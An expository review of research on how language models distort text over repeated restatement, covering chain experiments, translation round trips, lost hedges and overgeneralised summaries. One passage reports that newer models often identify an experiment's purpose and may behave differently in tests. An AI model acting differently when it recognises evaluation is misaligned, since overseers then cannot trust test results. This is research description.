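They could also compare the results with BERT's training text. Word frequencies in BERT's sentences matched that text fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Human raters found short BERT sentences about 10 points less natural than Wikipedia sentences on a 100-point scale, and longer ones worse still. BERT had learned which words go together much better than which statements make sense. For example, one of its sentences read "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

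### GPT-4's expectations

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4 with iterated in-context learning, which is closer to the human experiments. Each prompt contains data based on the model's previous answer, and the model doesn't change. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 1 so that the answers could vary.

In one task about cause and effect, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene turned on when a certain protein was absent, and how many of another 16 did when it was present. GPT-4 then predicted the results for samples of 100, and a computer used those predictions to generate data for two new samples of 16.

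When the researchers tested the elicited prior on new problems, it was only a little more useful for predicting GPT-4's answers than a uniform prior, which treats every causal strength as equally likely. Where the protein could turn the gene on, predictions from the elicited prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. Where the protein could turn the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior's typical error was slightly smaller.

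In another task, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and predicted how many heads would come up in 100. Most of its chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, which suggests an expectation that coins are completely biased. GPT-4 also estimated everyday quantities such as movie run times, cake baking times and the length of poems. Its most common answers matched people's, though Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. The largest difference was for the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more realistically.

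Zhu and Griffiths also asked GPT-4 about future events that it would often decline to predict if asked directly. For superhuman AI, they gave GPT-4 a year in which human-level AI had arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The computer then picked a new year for human-level AI between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The median final answer was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

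### When the end of a chain isn't the prior

All of this assumes that the model samples its answers from a posterior. Cui and Yu (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model can give nearly the same answer every time even at a temperature of 1, in which case the coin chains could end at the extremes for a different reason.

Suppose a model simply repeats the proportion of heads it is shown. After seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 in 100. The computer then flips a virtual coin with a 70% chance of heads ten times, and might get eight heads, or six. The number of heads can change at each step until it reaches zero or ten. After ten heads, the model predicts 100 in 100, so the computer can produce only heads from then on. Every chain eventually gets stuck at zero or ten heads, although no prior expectation about coins influences the model's predictions.

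With such a model, the distribution of final results depends on where the chains start. The average number of heads doesn't change from step to step, so 30% of chains that start with three heads in ten will end at all heads, and 70% of those that start with seven will. If the chains were sampling from a prior, they would end with the same distribution from any start. To distinguish the two cases, Cui and Yu varied the starting number and compared the results.

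| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, about as much as the argument predicts |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Away from all heads | Not clearly |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around 50% heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Toward few heads | No |

The original GPT-4 wasn't retested, so its result may still reflect a real expectation. But Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains from 30%, 50% and 70% heads, which average 50%. A model that only repeated proportions would have produced a similar pattern, with many chains ending near 0% or 100% heads.

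Their convergence check probably wouldn't have caught this. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another, so a distribution that spreads evenly in both directions can pass while its shape is still changing. By their estimate, the coin chains had converged after a single step, even though the answers continued to move toward the extremes.

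Chains can also pass Cui and Yu's test without measuring the model's prior. Every one of GPT-4o's coin chains ended with all heads, wherever it started, but Cui and Yu don't think the model's prior is that coins always land heads. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so chains could leave all tails but not all heads.

The question about superhuman AI has a similar weakness. If a model always added nine years to the date of human-level AI and had no other view on the matter, its chains would settle on a distribution with a median of about 2041, whatever year they started from, because the computer draws each new date between 2024 and the model's last answer. That is close to GPT-4's 2042. GPT-4 may not have reasoned this way, but the chains can't rule it out. For such a model, the final date would depend as much on the experimenters' choice of 2024 as on the model's expectations. *PriorProbe*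 (2026) notes more generally that where a chain ends can be biased if the experimenter's rule for generating data doesn't match the participant's own assumptions.

In Cui and Yu's lifespan task, every model reached similar distributions from different starting points. They took this as evidence of sampling, but a model with one fixed answer for each age could produce the same result, because the computer picks a new age at random each time. Asking a model about a 40-year-old man a hundred times would show more directly whether its answers vary.

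### Newer work

*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) extended iterated in-context learning to color naming. A model saw a few colors with made-up names and then named all 330 colors on a standard chart. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next step. The chains began with random names and developed more orderly systems, as human chains had in an earlier experiment. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of systems that people had produced. The other models ended with simpler systems that made fewer distinctions between colors. Those models may expect simple systems, or they may be worse at learning a complicated one from a few examples. Which explanation is right may not matter much for predicting what a chain will lose.

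In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measure a model's expectations without using chains. They record the probability the model gives to each possible answer when the prompt contains no useful evidence, and combine the results across many prompts. In one test, they gave small models random letters and asked how far someone had shifted them along the alphabet to encode a message. Because the letters were random, no answer was better than any other, but Gemma 3 4B strongly favored one particular shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may come from the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three.

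This method avoids waiting for convergence and doesn't assume that the model follows Bayes' rule. However, it needs access to the model's probabilities and a short list of possible answers. Neither is a problem for a question about ciphers, but a page of instructions can be restated in too many ways to list.

### From a prior to a restated instruction

None of these studies tested whether an elicited prior predicts how a model will restate an instruction, but it may help predict the direction of any change. Suppose a model restates an instruction to keep backups for 17 days, and the prior elicited from it with chains favors about 30 days. If the number changes, a reasonable guess is that it will move toward 30.

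We can't predict from the prior alone how fast this will happen. In the weighted-average formula, elicitation estimates *m*, the value that chains approach, while the speed depends on *w*, the weight on the message received. With a weight of 0.9, the 17 days would become about 25 after ten hops, and with a weight of 1 they would stay at 17. Elicitation tasks deliberately give the participant incomplete evidence, such as ten coin flips or a man's current age. But a model restating an instruction can copy the number it was given, so its weight for clearly stated numbers may be very close to 1.

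Priors probably matter more when an instruction is vague. For example, an agent that restates "delete old backups" more precisely has to decide what "old" means, and may write "older than 30 days".

Chains of restatements may also continue to depend on their starting point. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that repeated rephrasing sometimes settles into a small set of recurring sentences. If those sentences are close paraphrases of the original, they are weak evidence of what the model would have written without it.

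Elicited priors are least informative about omissions. Yamakoshi and colleagues' chains kept every sentence at a fixed length, so they couldn't show whether BERT tends to shorten sentences. The lifespan and coin tasks required an answer at every step, so they couldn't measure omissions either. A model could have a sensible idea of how long people keep backups and still leave the sentence about backups out of its instructions to the next agent.

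## Chains of language models rewriting text

To see what a model leaves out when it passes on a whole text, Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT-3 the materials from five earlier chain experiments with people. They asked it to summarize a story, making it shorter and omitting some information if necessary, and then to summarize its own summary in the same way. They ran five chains for each experiment, usually of three summaries, using the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023.

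### What ChatGPT kept

ChatGPT favored the same kinds of content as people had in the original experiments. The last column of the table gives the estimated difference, in percentage points, between the share of favored content ChatGPT retained and the share of other content it retained.

| Content that people favored | Example | Example of other content | ChatGPT's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype-consistent | A wife cooks for her husband's boss | She goes out for drinks with friends | 6 |
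| Negative | A passenger sits by a man with a nasty cold | She gets a seat in business class | 12 |
| Social | A student has an affair with a professor | The student oversleeps and misses a lecture | 32 |
| Threat-related | A running shoe's strap can sprain ankles | The shoe's fabric may smell | 52 |

The fifth experiment used two invented creation myths. ChatGPT kept details that were negative, social or biologically strange, such as hairs that turn into spiders, about 8 points more often than other details. The story about the passenger, from Bebbington and colleagues, also contained ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag. Like people, ChatGPT usually resolved the ambiguity negatively.

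In the human experiment on stereotypes, the first people in each chain kept more of the details that broke the stereotype, and the preference for consistent details appeared only later. ChatGPT, however, favored consistent details from the first summary. People remembered gossip no better than other social information, while ChatGPT clearly preferred gossip, which accounts for much of its large gap on social content.

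Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to ChatGPT's training text, because people wrote most of it and it already favours the kinds of things they like to pass on. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* also takes the match as a sign that the laboratory biases operate in real-world culture. These stories seem like weak evidence for that, since an affair with a professor is the plot, and any competent summary would keep it and leave out details like the weather. Most of the experiments also used a single story, and five chains from one story show how consistently a model treats that story, though it may treat others differently.

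The text changed mostly in the first summary and hardly at all after that. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, using 116 stories, each retold three times. ChatGPT shortened a story sharply in the first retelling and then nearly repeated itself. In the human chains, 55% to 60% of the words and concepts were new at every retelling.

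In one story, a lonely old man likes to talk politics with his neighbors, who pretend to have work to do so they can get away. In ChatGPT's first retelling, the neighbors declined "due to work", as if the excuse were true, and its next two retellings kept this error. People retelling the story made a much larger error. By their third retelling, the man and his wife were fighting over politics, though nobody does in the original. The comparison slightly favors ChatGPT, because the people wrote from memory while ChatGPT had the text in its context window.

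### Fifty hops and four properties

Three hops are too few to show where a chain ends up. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 hops with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Their three tasks were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, and to continue it.

Software then scored each version on four properties. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text was rude or disrespectful. Positivity ran from −1 to 1, difficulty was roughly the number of years of schooling a reader would need, and length was the number of characters.

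Suppose the line in their attractor estimate has an intercept *I* of 0.4 and a slope *s* of 0.2 for positivity. The attractor, *I* / (1 − *s*), is then 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and its strength, 1 − *s*, is 0.8. A text that starts at −0.5 should reach 0.3 after 50 hops, which closes 80% of its distance from the attractor. Another 50 hops should take it to 0.46.

The strength describes the whole chain, so it doesn't show when the change happened. A steady pull of about 3% per hop would give a strength of 0.8 over 50 hops, and so would one large jump at the first hop followed by no further change. To tell these apart, Perez and colleagues compared the texts at each later hop with those after the first. In most cases they became significantly different, though less often when the task was to rephrase. Testing only a single hop would have been misleading about toxicity. When the task was to take inspiration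 from a text, Mistral 7B's first texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3, but after nine hops the Llama texts were much less toxic.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor under this definition. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. This is partly due to the tasks themselves, since a model that continues a story passes on mostly new material and doesn't need to preserve the old. But further experiments that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed gave the same result.

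Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, and in most chains it dropped to nearly zero very quickly. The models' final training in following instructions seems to be part of the reason. Perez and colleagues compared two of the models with versions without this training, which appeared to strengthen the attractors for toxicity. It weakened those for difficulty, where people's preferences vary more.

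Texts from both Llama models ended in two clusters, one positive and one negative. A straight line fitted to such data may put the attractor between the clusters, at a value that few texts reach. The four properties also don't measure whether a text is still accurate. A news story could keep its tone, length and difficulty for 50 hops while every name in it changed.

### A hundred round trips through another language

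Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured accuracy. They had small models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English passages into another language and back 100 times. The passages were 100 to 200 words long and came from news articles, film scripts and book summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split each version into single statements and judged how many of them the original supported. The score does not count omissions as errors.

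In their main example, which passed through Thai, the original text describes a lorry driver who is fined after slabs fall off his vehicle on a bend and write off a £50,000 car. After ten round trips, a bus is fined $50,000 because a large rock came off it. After 50, the bus receives $50,000 in compensation, and there has been an explosion. After 100, the compensation goes to a small car that collided with the rock. The figure of 50,000 survived throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, so checking the amount alone would have revealed only the change of currency.

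Chains through French lost accuracy much more slowly than chains through Thai. On news articles, the average rate of loss through Thai was 4.5 times the French rate for Llama and more than 5 times for Mistral. French resembles English more closely, and the models had probably seen far more of it in training. Mistral lost accuracy slightly faster through Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, than through Chinese, which suggests that training matters more than the alphabet.

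Mohamed and colleagues also tried different temperatures on the French chains. At temperatures near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two round trips and then almost stopped falling, although they call distortion unavoidable. At a temperature of 1, accuracy kept falling. Stricter prompts also helped. A prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more than a plain request to translate.

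A follow-up by Geng and colleagues helps explain why. If a model always picks the most probable next word, the same input nearly always produces the same output, so a chain that returns to an earlier sentence will then loop. Qwen2.5 7B, repeatedly asked to rephrase "We begin with a prologue", kept switching between "begin" and "start". When the model chose its words more randomly, chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. Because a loop repeats the same sentences, a chain that enters one early will probably stay close to the original, while a chain that enters one after several bad translations will preserve the mistakes.

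### Telling models to be accurate

The wording of the task affected the results in both sets of experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested the effect of wording on its own by repeating a 2025 telephone-game experiment by Liu and colleagues (separate from Liu's study of AI agents' notes). In the original, each of 15 agents had to pass the message on in its own words "as accurately as possible". The replication used this instruction, one without the request for accuracy, and one that asked agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Each comparison had a sample size of 100.

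The messages' similarity to the source fell significantly faster when the models weren't asked to be accurate. The earlier finding of high-fidelity chains therefore shows that models can follow an instruction to be accurate, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate without one.

*The PIMMUR Principles* goes further and treats the fidelity as an artifact of the prompt. This is a fair criticism of simulations of everyday rumor. But Allport and Postman also told their volunteers to be accurate, and those chains still lost most of the details, so the instruction is normal in laboratory chains and doesn't guarantee fidelity in people. Someone who wants a message to arrive intact can easily add it.

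In the other comparison, the chains with no request did not differ significantly from those told to be inaccurate, but this is weak evidence that making no request is as bad as asking for errors. The estimated difference was larger than in the first comparison (0.044 against 0.011) and much less precise, so more chains might well have shown a significant difference.

Another problem is that models, especially newer ones, can often identify the purpose of an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* also gave six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from hundreds of simulations of social behavior and asked what each was for. The models identified the purpose in 65% of cases, compared with 51% for older models in a smaller pilot. A model that recognizes a game of telephone may behave differently from one that is relaying a message at work, though nobody seems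 to have measured how much this affects a chain.

### Newer models and longer editing jobs

Newer models have replaced all those that the teams of Acerbi and Stubbersfield, Breithaupt, Perez, and Mohamed tested. Mohamed and colleagues used only models with seven to nine billion parameters, which were small even in 2025. The rates of loss in these studies are therefore mostly of historical interest, and it is more useful to ask whether better models still lose content over many rewrites.

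Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting and music notation. They used pairs of edits in which the second edit should undo the first. For example, a model had to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back into one in date order. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, a program compared the result with the original and gave it a score, where 100 means nothing of substance has changed.

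| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |

The best model of early 2026 did far better than GPT-4o but still lost almost a fifth by the end. Short tests predicted the results of long ones poorly, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 started level and finished 16 points apart. Losses slowed over time. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept losing 3.2% per pair of edits, it would have finished at about 72 instead of 81. Losses also depended heavily on the kind of document, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code with essentially no loss.

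Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, got a much more encouraging result from GPT-5.5. They had it revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each to improve the writing while preserving every claim, method, result and number. At a temperature of zero, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the original, first revision and final version of ten abstracts. It gave all of them full marks for technical accuracy and always preferred the final version.

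I would expect some of the gap between these results to come from the tasks.

 

Once GPT-5.5 has polished an abstract, there is little left to fix, so it soon stops changing the text. A model that splits and merges a ledger has to rebuild the document every time, and it can drop an entry with each rebuild. The measures also differ. Laban and colleagues found that general-purpose similarity scores, including ratings from a language model acting as judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in their own detailed scores. Gemini may therefore have missed some small changes in the ten abstracts to which it gave full marks.

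### Models in conversation

Agents often exchange text in groups instead of passing it down a line. In small preliminary simulations, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, found that stories became similar fastest when each of ten agents read the stories of all the others. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports similar convergence in images. Models turned descriptions into pictures and pictures back into descriptions, and 700 separate runs ended on 12 visual motifs.

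Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic or a goal. Their models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents kept using new words, but their subject matter stayed close to where it started, a pattern Kong and colleagues call semantic collapse. Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length, ranged more widely.

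They tried 13 ways of preventing it, such as mixing different models, asking for more variety and adding random outside material every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased one model's vocabulary 36-fold while its range of meaning shrank. A single model talking to itself leveled off in the same way, so agents being too eager to agree with one another is probably not the cause. The models didn't all end up with similar text. GPT-5.6 Luna's tone, for instance, became more detached over time, while three others became warmer.

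"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these results. The variety of meanings within a stretch of conversation fell by only 0.02 on a scale that runs up to 1. Much of the evidence is that the conversations stayed close to their first ten rounds, which is a weakness in a group meant to produce new ideas but would be useful in one that has to remember what its user asked for. The agents could see recent messages and retrieve older ones, so the experiment can't show what happens when each agent receives only the previous agent's version.

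### What a single edit can change

If most of the change comes at the first hop, studies of a single edit can help explain what happens in a chain. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

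The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions moved the essays further and in much the same direction, toward a kind of essay that none of the students had written. This happened even when the researchers asked for minimal edits. Some of the shift may come from the experts' comments. The experts often asked for better evidence or reasoning, so a model told to fix only the grammar had conflicting instructions. The measure also mixes style with meaning. The models were small and cheap, and newer ones have since overtaken them, so stronger models may do better.

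A language model can change a writer's argument even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, given that instruction, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. It removed the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, which now supports the opposite conclusion. The sentence is still fluent, and an agent that received only this version could not tell which half the student meant.

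## How hedges and qualifiers disappear

When Claude Haiku corrected the student's essay, it removed "perhaps" without leaving a visible gap. Deleting "probably" from "The leak probably comes from the pump" also leaves a complete sentence about the same leak and pump, so someone who never saw the original has no reason to suspect that its writer was unsure. The next reader would notice if "pump" were missing, because the sentence would be unfinished. Dropping "probably" also barely changes a similarity score. Words that limit a claim are just as easy to lose. "The drug helped adults under 40" can become "The drug helped" without sounding incomplete.

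AI agents sometimes have no way to express uncertainty in the requests they send. An agent that can't decide between two databases still has to name one when it requests a search, and its request looks exactly like one from an agent that was certain. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it confidence laundering when another agent receives such a request and trusts it more than it should.

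### Spoken economic forecasts

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (earlier circulated as "Lost in Transmission"), measured how much more easily people lose signs of a claim's reliability than the claim itself when they pass it on. They recorded forecasts that house prices in an unnamed American city, or the revenue of an unnamed retailer, would rise or fall. The speaker sounded either reliable or unreliable. In some recordings, the reliable and unreliable versions differed only in words such as "definitely" and "possibly". In others, the unreliable speaker also stumbled, cited poor sources and admitted to having no credentials.

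In the main experiment, 540 people each heard two forecasts and recorded voice messages to pass them on. They could win $20 if their messages changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original forecasts did, so they had a reason to include everything relevant. Another 1,510 people listened to either the originals or the relayed messages.

Depending on the coder, 87% to 95% of the relayed messages included the prediction, but only 30% to 45% gave any sign of its reliability. Lack of room doesn't explain the omission, because even among messages of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, the coders all agreed that reliability came up in only about 20%.

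Listeners who heard the original forecasts rated the reliable ones 1.18 standard deviations above the unreliable ones. After the forecasts were relayed once, that gap shrank by about 90%, to 0.12, while the corresponding gap between predicted rises and falls shrank by only about a third. Average perceived reliability stayed about the same, because the unreliable forecasts gained about as much as the reliable ones lost. People who heard the originals changed their own expectations about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while people who heard relayed versions changed theirs about equally after both.

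Speakers left out reliability information even though they rated it about as useful for winning the bonus as the prediction itself and remembered it well when asked afterward. In a separate experiment, 62% of people chose to be paid for passing on reliability rather than the prediction. Even when the researchers told people that both counted equally, 65% of the reliability information was lost. When they also put a reminder in large red letters on the recording screen, nearly 80% of messages mentioned reliability and the loss fell to 39%.

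Graeber and colleagues conclude that reliability often doesn't come to mind while people are speaking. This fits the results well, because people in the last two experiments already knew that their bonus depended on it, so the reminder gave them no new reason to mention it. However, the reminder also increased the loss of information about the prediction itself from 40% to 53%.

They suggest two reasons why reliability comes to mind less easily. One is that people seldom ask about it. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, a language model identified 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only secondhand, and just two were about how certain or reliable the answer was. The other is that hedges are so alike. It is harder to recall which forecast included "maybe" than which included an argument about building permits, because any forecast could include "maybe".

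Stating reliability as a number didn't solve the problem either. When the original speakers said they were 10% or 90% confident, about half of the relayed messages mentioned reliability, but the loss measured from listeners' beliefs was still 89%.

### A news article after 100 hops

A language model restating a message has the whole text in its context window, so it shouldn't forget a hedge the way a person might, but it can still leave the hedge out.

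The first of five studies in *Lost Before Translation* used a 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. The researchers marked 26 details in the article and ran 100 chains of 100 hops with Gemini 3.0 Flash. An average of 8.8 details remained at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 hops, after which the number hardly changed. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader did not restore any of the lost details.

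Hedges had a half-life of one hop, and quotations and percentages had half-lives of one to three. Dates and the council's vote survived to the end about a third of the time, and the city's name survived in every chain. The text shrank to about 50 words and lost two thirds of the marked details, but its similarity to the original was still 0.78, so the score reflected little of that loss.

*Lost Before Translation* interprets the loss of hedges as a sign of certainty inflation, in which a tentative claim becomes a firm one. The library article is weak evidence for this. It contained only two marked hedges: a councilman's argument that the budget was "likely to increase", and a statement that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", which isn't much of a hedge. The claims marked in the article also had a half-life of one hop, and only 1% of people who later read relayed versions could identify the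 councilman. In many chains, his whole objection had probably disappeared along with its "likely". People who read those versions would know less about the plan, but they wouldn't have been given a guess as a fact. To measure certainty inflation, the researchers would have to count the cases in which a claim survived without its hedge.

The prompt probably also accounts for much of the missing detail. At each of the 100 hops, it instructed the model to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." A model that keeps the city and drops a councilman's doubts is arguably following that instruction. The researchers tested only this relay prompt and one model, so they can't say how much of the loss the prompt caused, but Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains kept more when the prompt told models not to omit anything.

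The prompt probably doesn't fully explain lost hedges, because models also change how certain a text sounds when the prompt doesn't ask them to select anything. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model compared the certainty of each paraphrase with that of the original, and its judgments matched the human consensus better than a typical person's did. Certainty differed in 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. In one case, a report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

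### Overconfident texts become more cautious

The second study in *Lost Before Translation* tested certainty more directly. The researchers wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with wording that ranged from "remains speculative" to "mathematical fact", and ran 100 chains from each. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hops, they all scored close to 4.4. The two most hedged texts rose by an average of 1.7 points, while the three most assertive fell by 2.3.

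A pull toward the middle makes a cautious text firmer and an overconfident one milder, so this result can fit with the idea that relays inflate certainty. Graeber and colleagues found the same two-way movement in people after one retelling.

Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. The choice of source sentences may be part of the reason. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences for containing an expression such as "suggests", and a tendency to move sentences toward moderate certainty would raise more of those than it lowered. The models may also have a separate upward bias, which testing them on overconfident sentences would help to reveal. The changes kept accumulating in the medical chains, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40%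 after five.

The figure of 4.4 may not apply to other subjects. All ten texts were about sweeteners, and the most assertive one called doubt about them "pure delusion", a phrase that a model might tone down just because it is absurd. Chains about the boiling point of water might settle at a much higher figure. But if texts on a subject do end up equally confident, readers can no longer tell a guess from a well-supported finding, even when the average confidence is reasonable.

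### Scientific findings without their limits

A summary can overstate a finding by dropping the limits on who or what the finding applies to, even if it keeps every "may". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned results about particular people into general statements, moved past-tense results into the present tense, or turned descriptions into recommendations.

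One trial found that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were already receiving certain treatments. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, but left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the 100 summaries contained one when the prompt only asked for a summary, and when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

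| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. The request might also lead a model to avoid false facts but not overly broad claims.

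Some changes that count as broader conclusions would mislead few readers, such as changing "was associated with" to "is associated with". The comparison with human writers is more informative because it applied the same standard to both. By that standard, experts' summaries for a medical journal's digest did not differ significantly from the original articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

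These models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, instead compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified general statements. The closest newer test is the set of paraphrasing experiments by Belem and colleagues, whose results conflict with the earlier work on whether lowering the temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero, whereas Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word made changes in certainty more common. The measures and models differed, but a low temperature is evidently not a dependable way to protect qualifiers.

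### Viewpoints, arguments and emotions

Attributions such as "some observers suggest" also limit a claim, by showing that it is somebody's view. In the third study in *Lost Before Translation*, the source text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data. After 100 hops, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. The model increasingly presented the disagreement as a framework with components, though it rarely took a side. The researchers counted a view as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they could have missed views that survived in a brief paraphrase.

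The fourth study used four arguments about housing and four about a controversial campus speaker. When one message contained all the arguments on an issue, the chains kept 25% of the key terms from the more persuasive arguments and 14% from the weaker ones. They kept arguments for and against about equally well. When each argument had its own message, persuasiveness made little difference, so a weak but valid objection may be better preserved if it is sent separately.

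Strong emotion faded as well. In the fifth study, the most excited of five posts about a new job fell in intensity from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. In a second set of posts, anger, anxiety and joy were usually still recognizable after 100 hops, but only 4% of the disgusted posts still read as disgusted, and 61% had become hopeful. The final rewrite, which used a new instruction and was meant for a human reader, then cut the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious from 96% to 27%, a far larger change than 100 hops with the original prompt had made.

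### How people judged the relayed texts

The researchers also showed original or relayed texts to about 200 people per study. Those who read the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed version, mostly because the relayed version no longer contained the answers. Readers also rated the shorter, relayed article as less informative.

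The sweetener texts gained credibility when relayed. On a seven-point scale, the rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. This result and the finding that people learn less from relayed text come from different texts in separate experiments, so together they don't show that people trust relayed text more while learning less from it. The sweetener originals were deliberately extreme, and readers may have preferred a more normal style. Relayed versions of the emotional posts, by contrast, seemed less genuine than the originals.

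Readers were also more willing to share the hedged sweetener text after the model had relayed it (an average rating of 4.20, compared with 3.19 for the original), but they were no more willing to use sweeteners themselves.

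## How instructions fare on the way down through management layers

Companies had delegation chains long before AI agents did. A vice-president explains the board's decision to a supervisor, who explains it to the next manager down, and so on until it reaches the workers. According to often-repeated figures, about two thirds of what a board says reaches the vice-presidents, and only a fifth reaches the workers.

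### The Nichols figures

These figures appear in Ralph Nichols's *Barriers To Communication*, a 1965 speech to company training directors. Nichols, who headed a communications program at the University of Minnesota, credited them to the Savage-Lewis Corporation, a Minneapolis advertising communications firm that he said had carefully studied 100 industries. These typically had five levels of management above the workers, so a message from the top had to be passed on five times to reach them.

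| Who receives the message | Share that arrives | Share that survives this hop | Share that would arrive if every hop lost equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 67% | 67% | 72% |
| General supervisor | 56% | 84% | 53% |
| Plant manager | 40% | 71% | 38% |
| Foreman | 30% | 75% | 28% |
| Workers | 20% | 67% | 20% |

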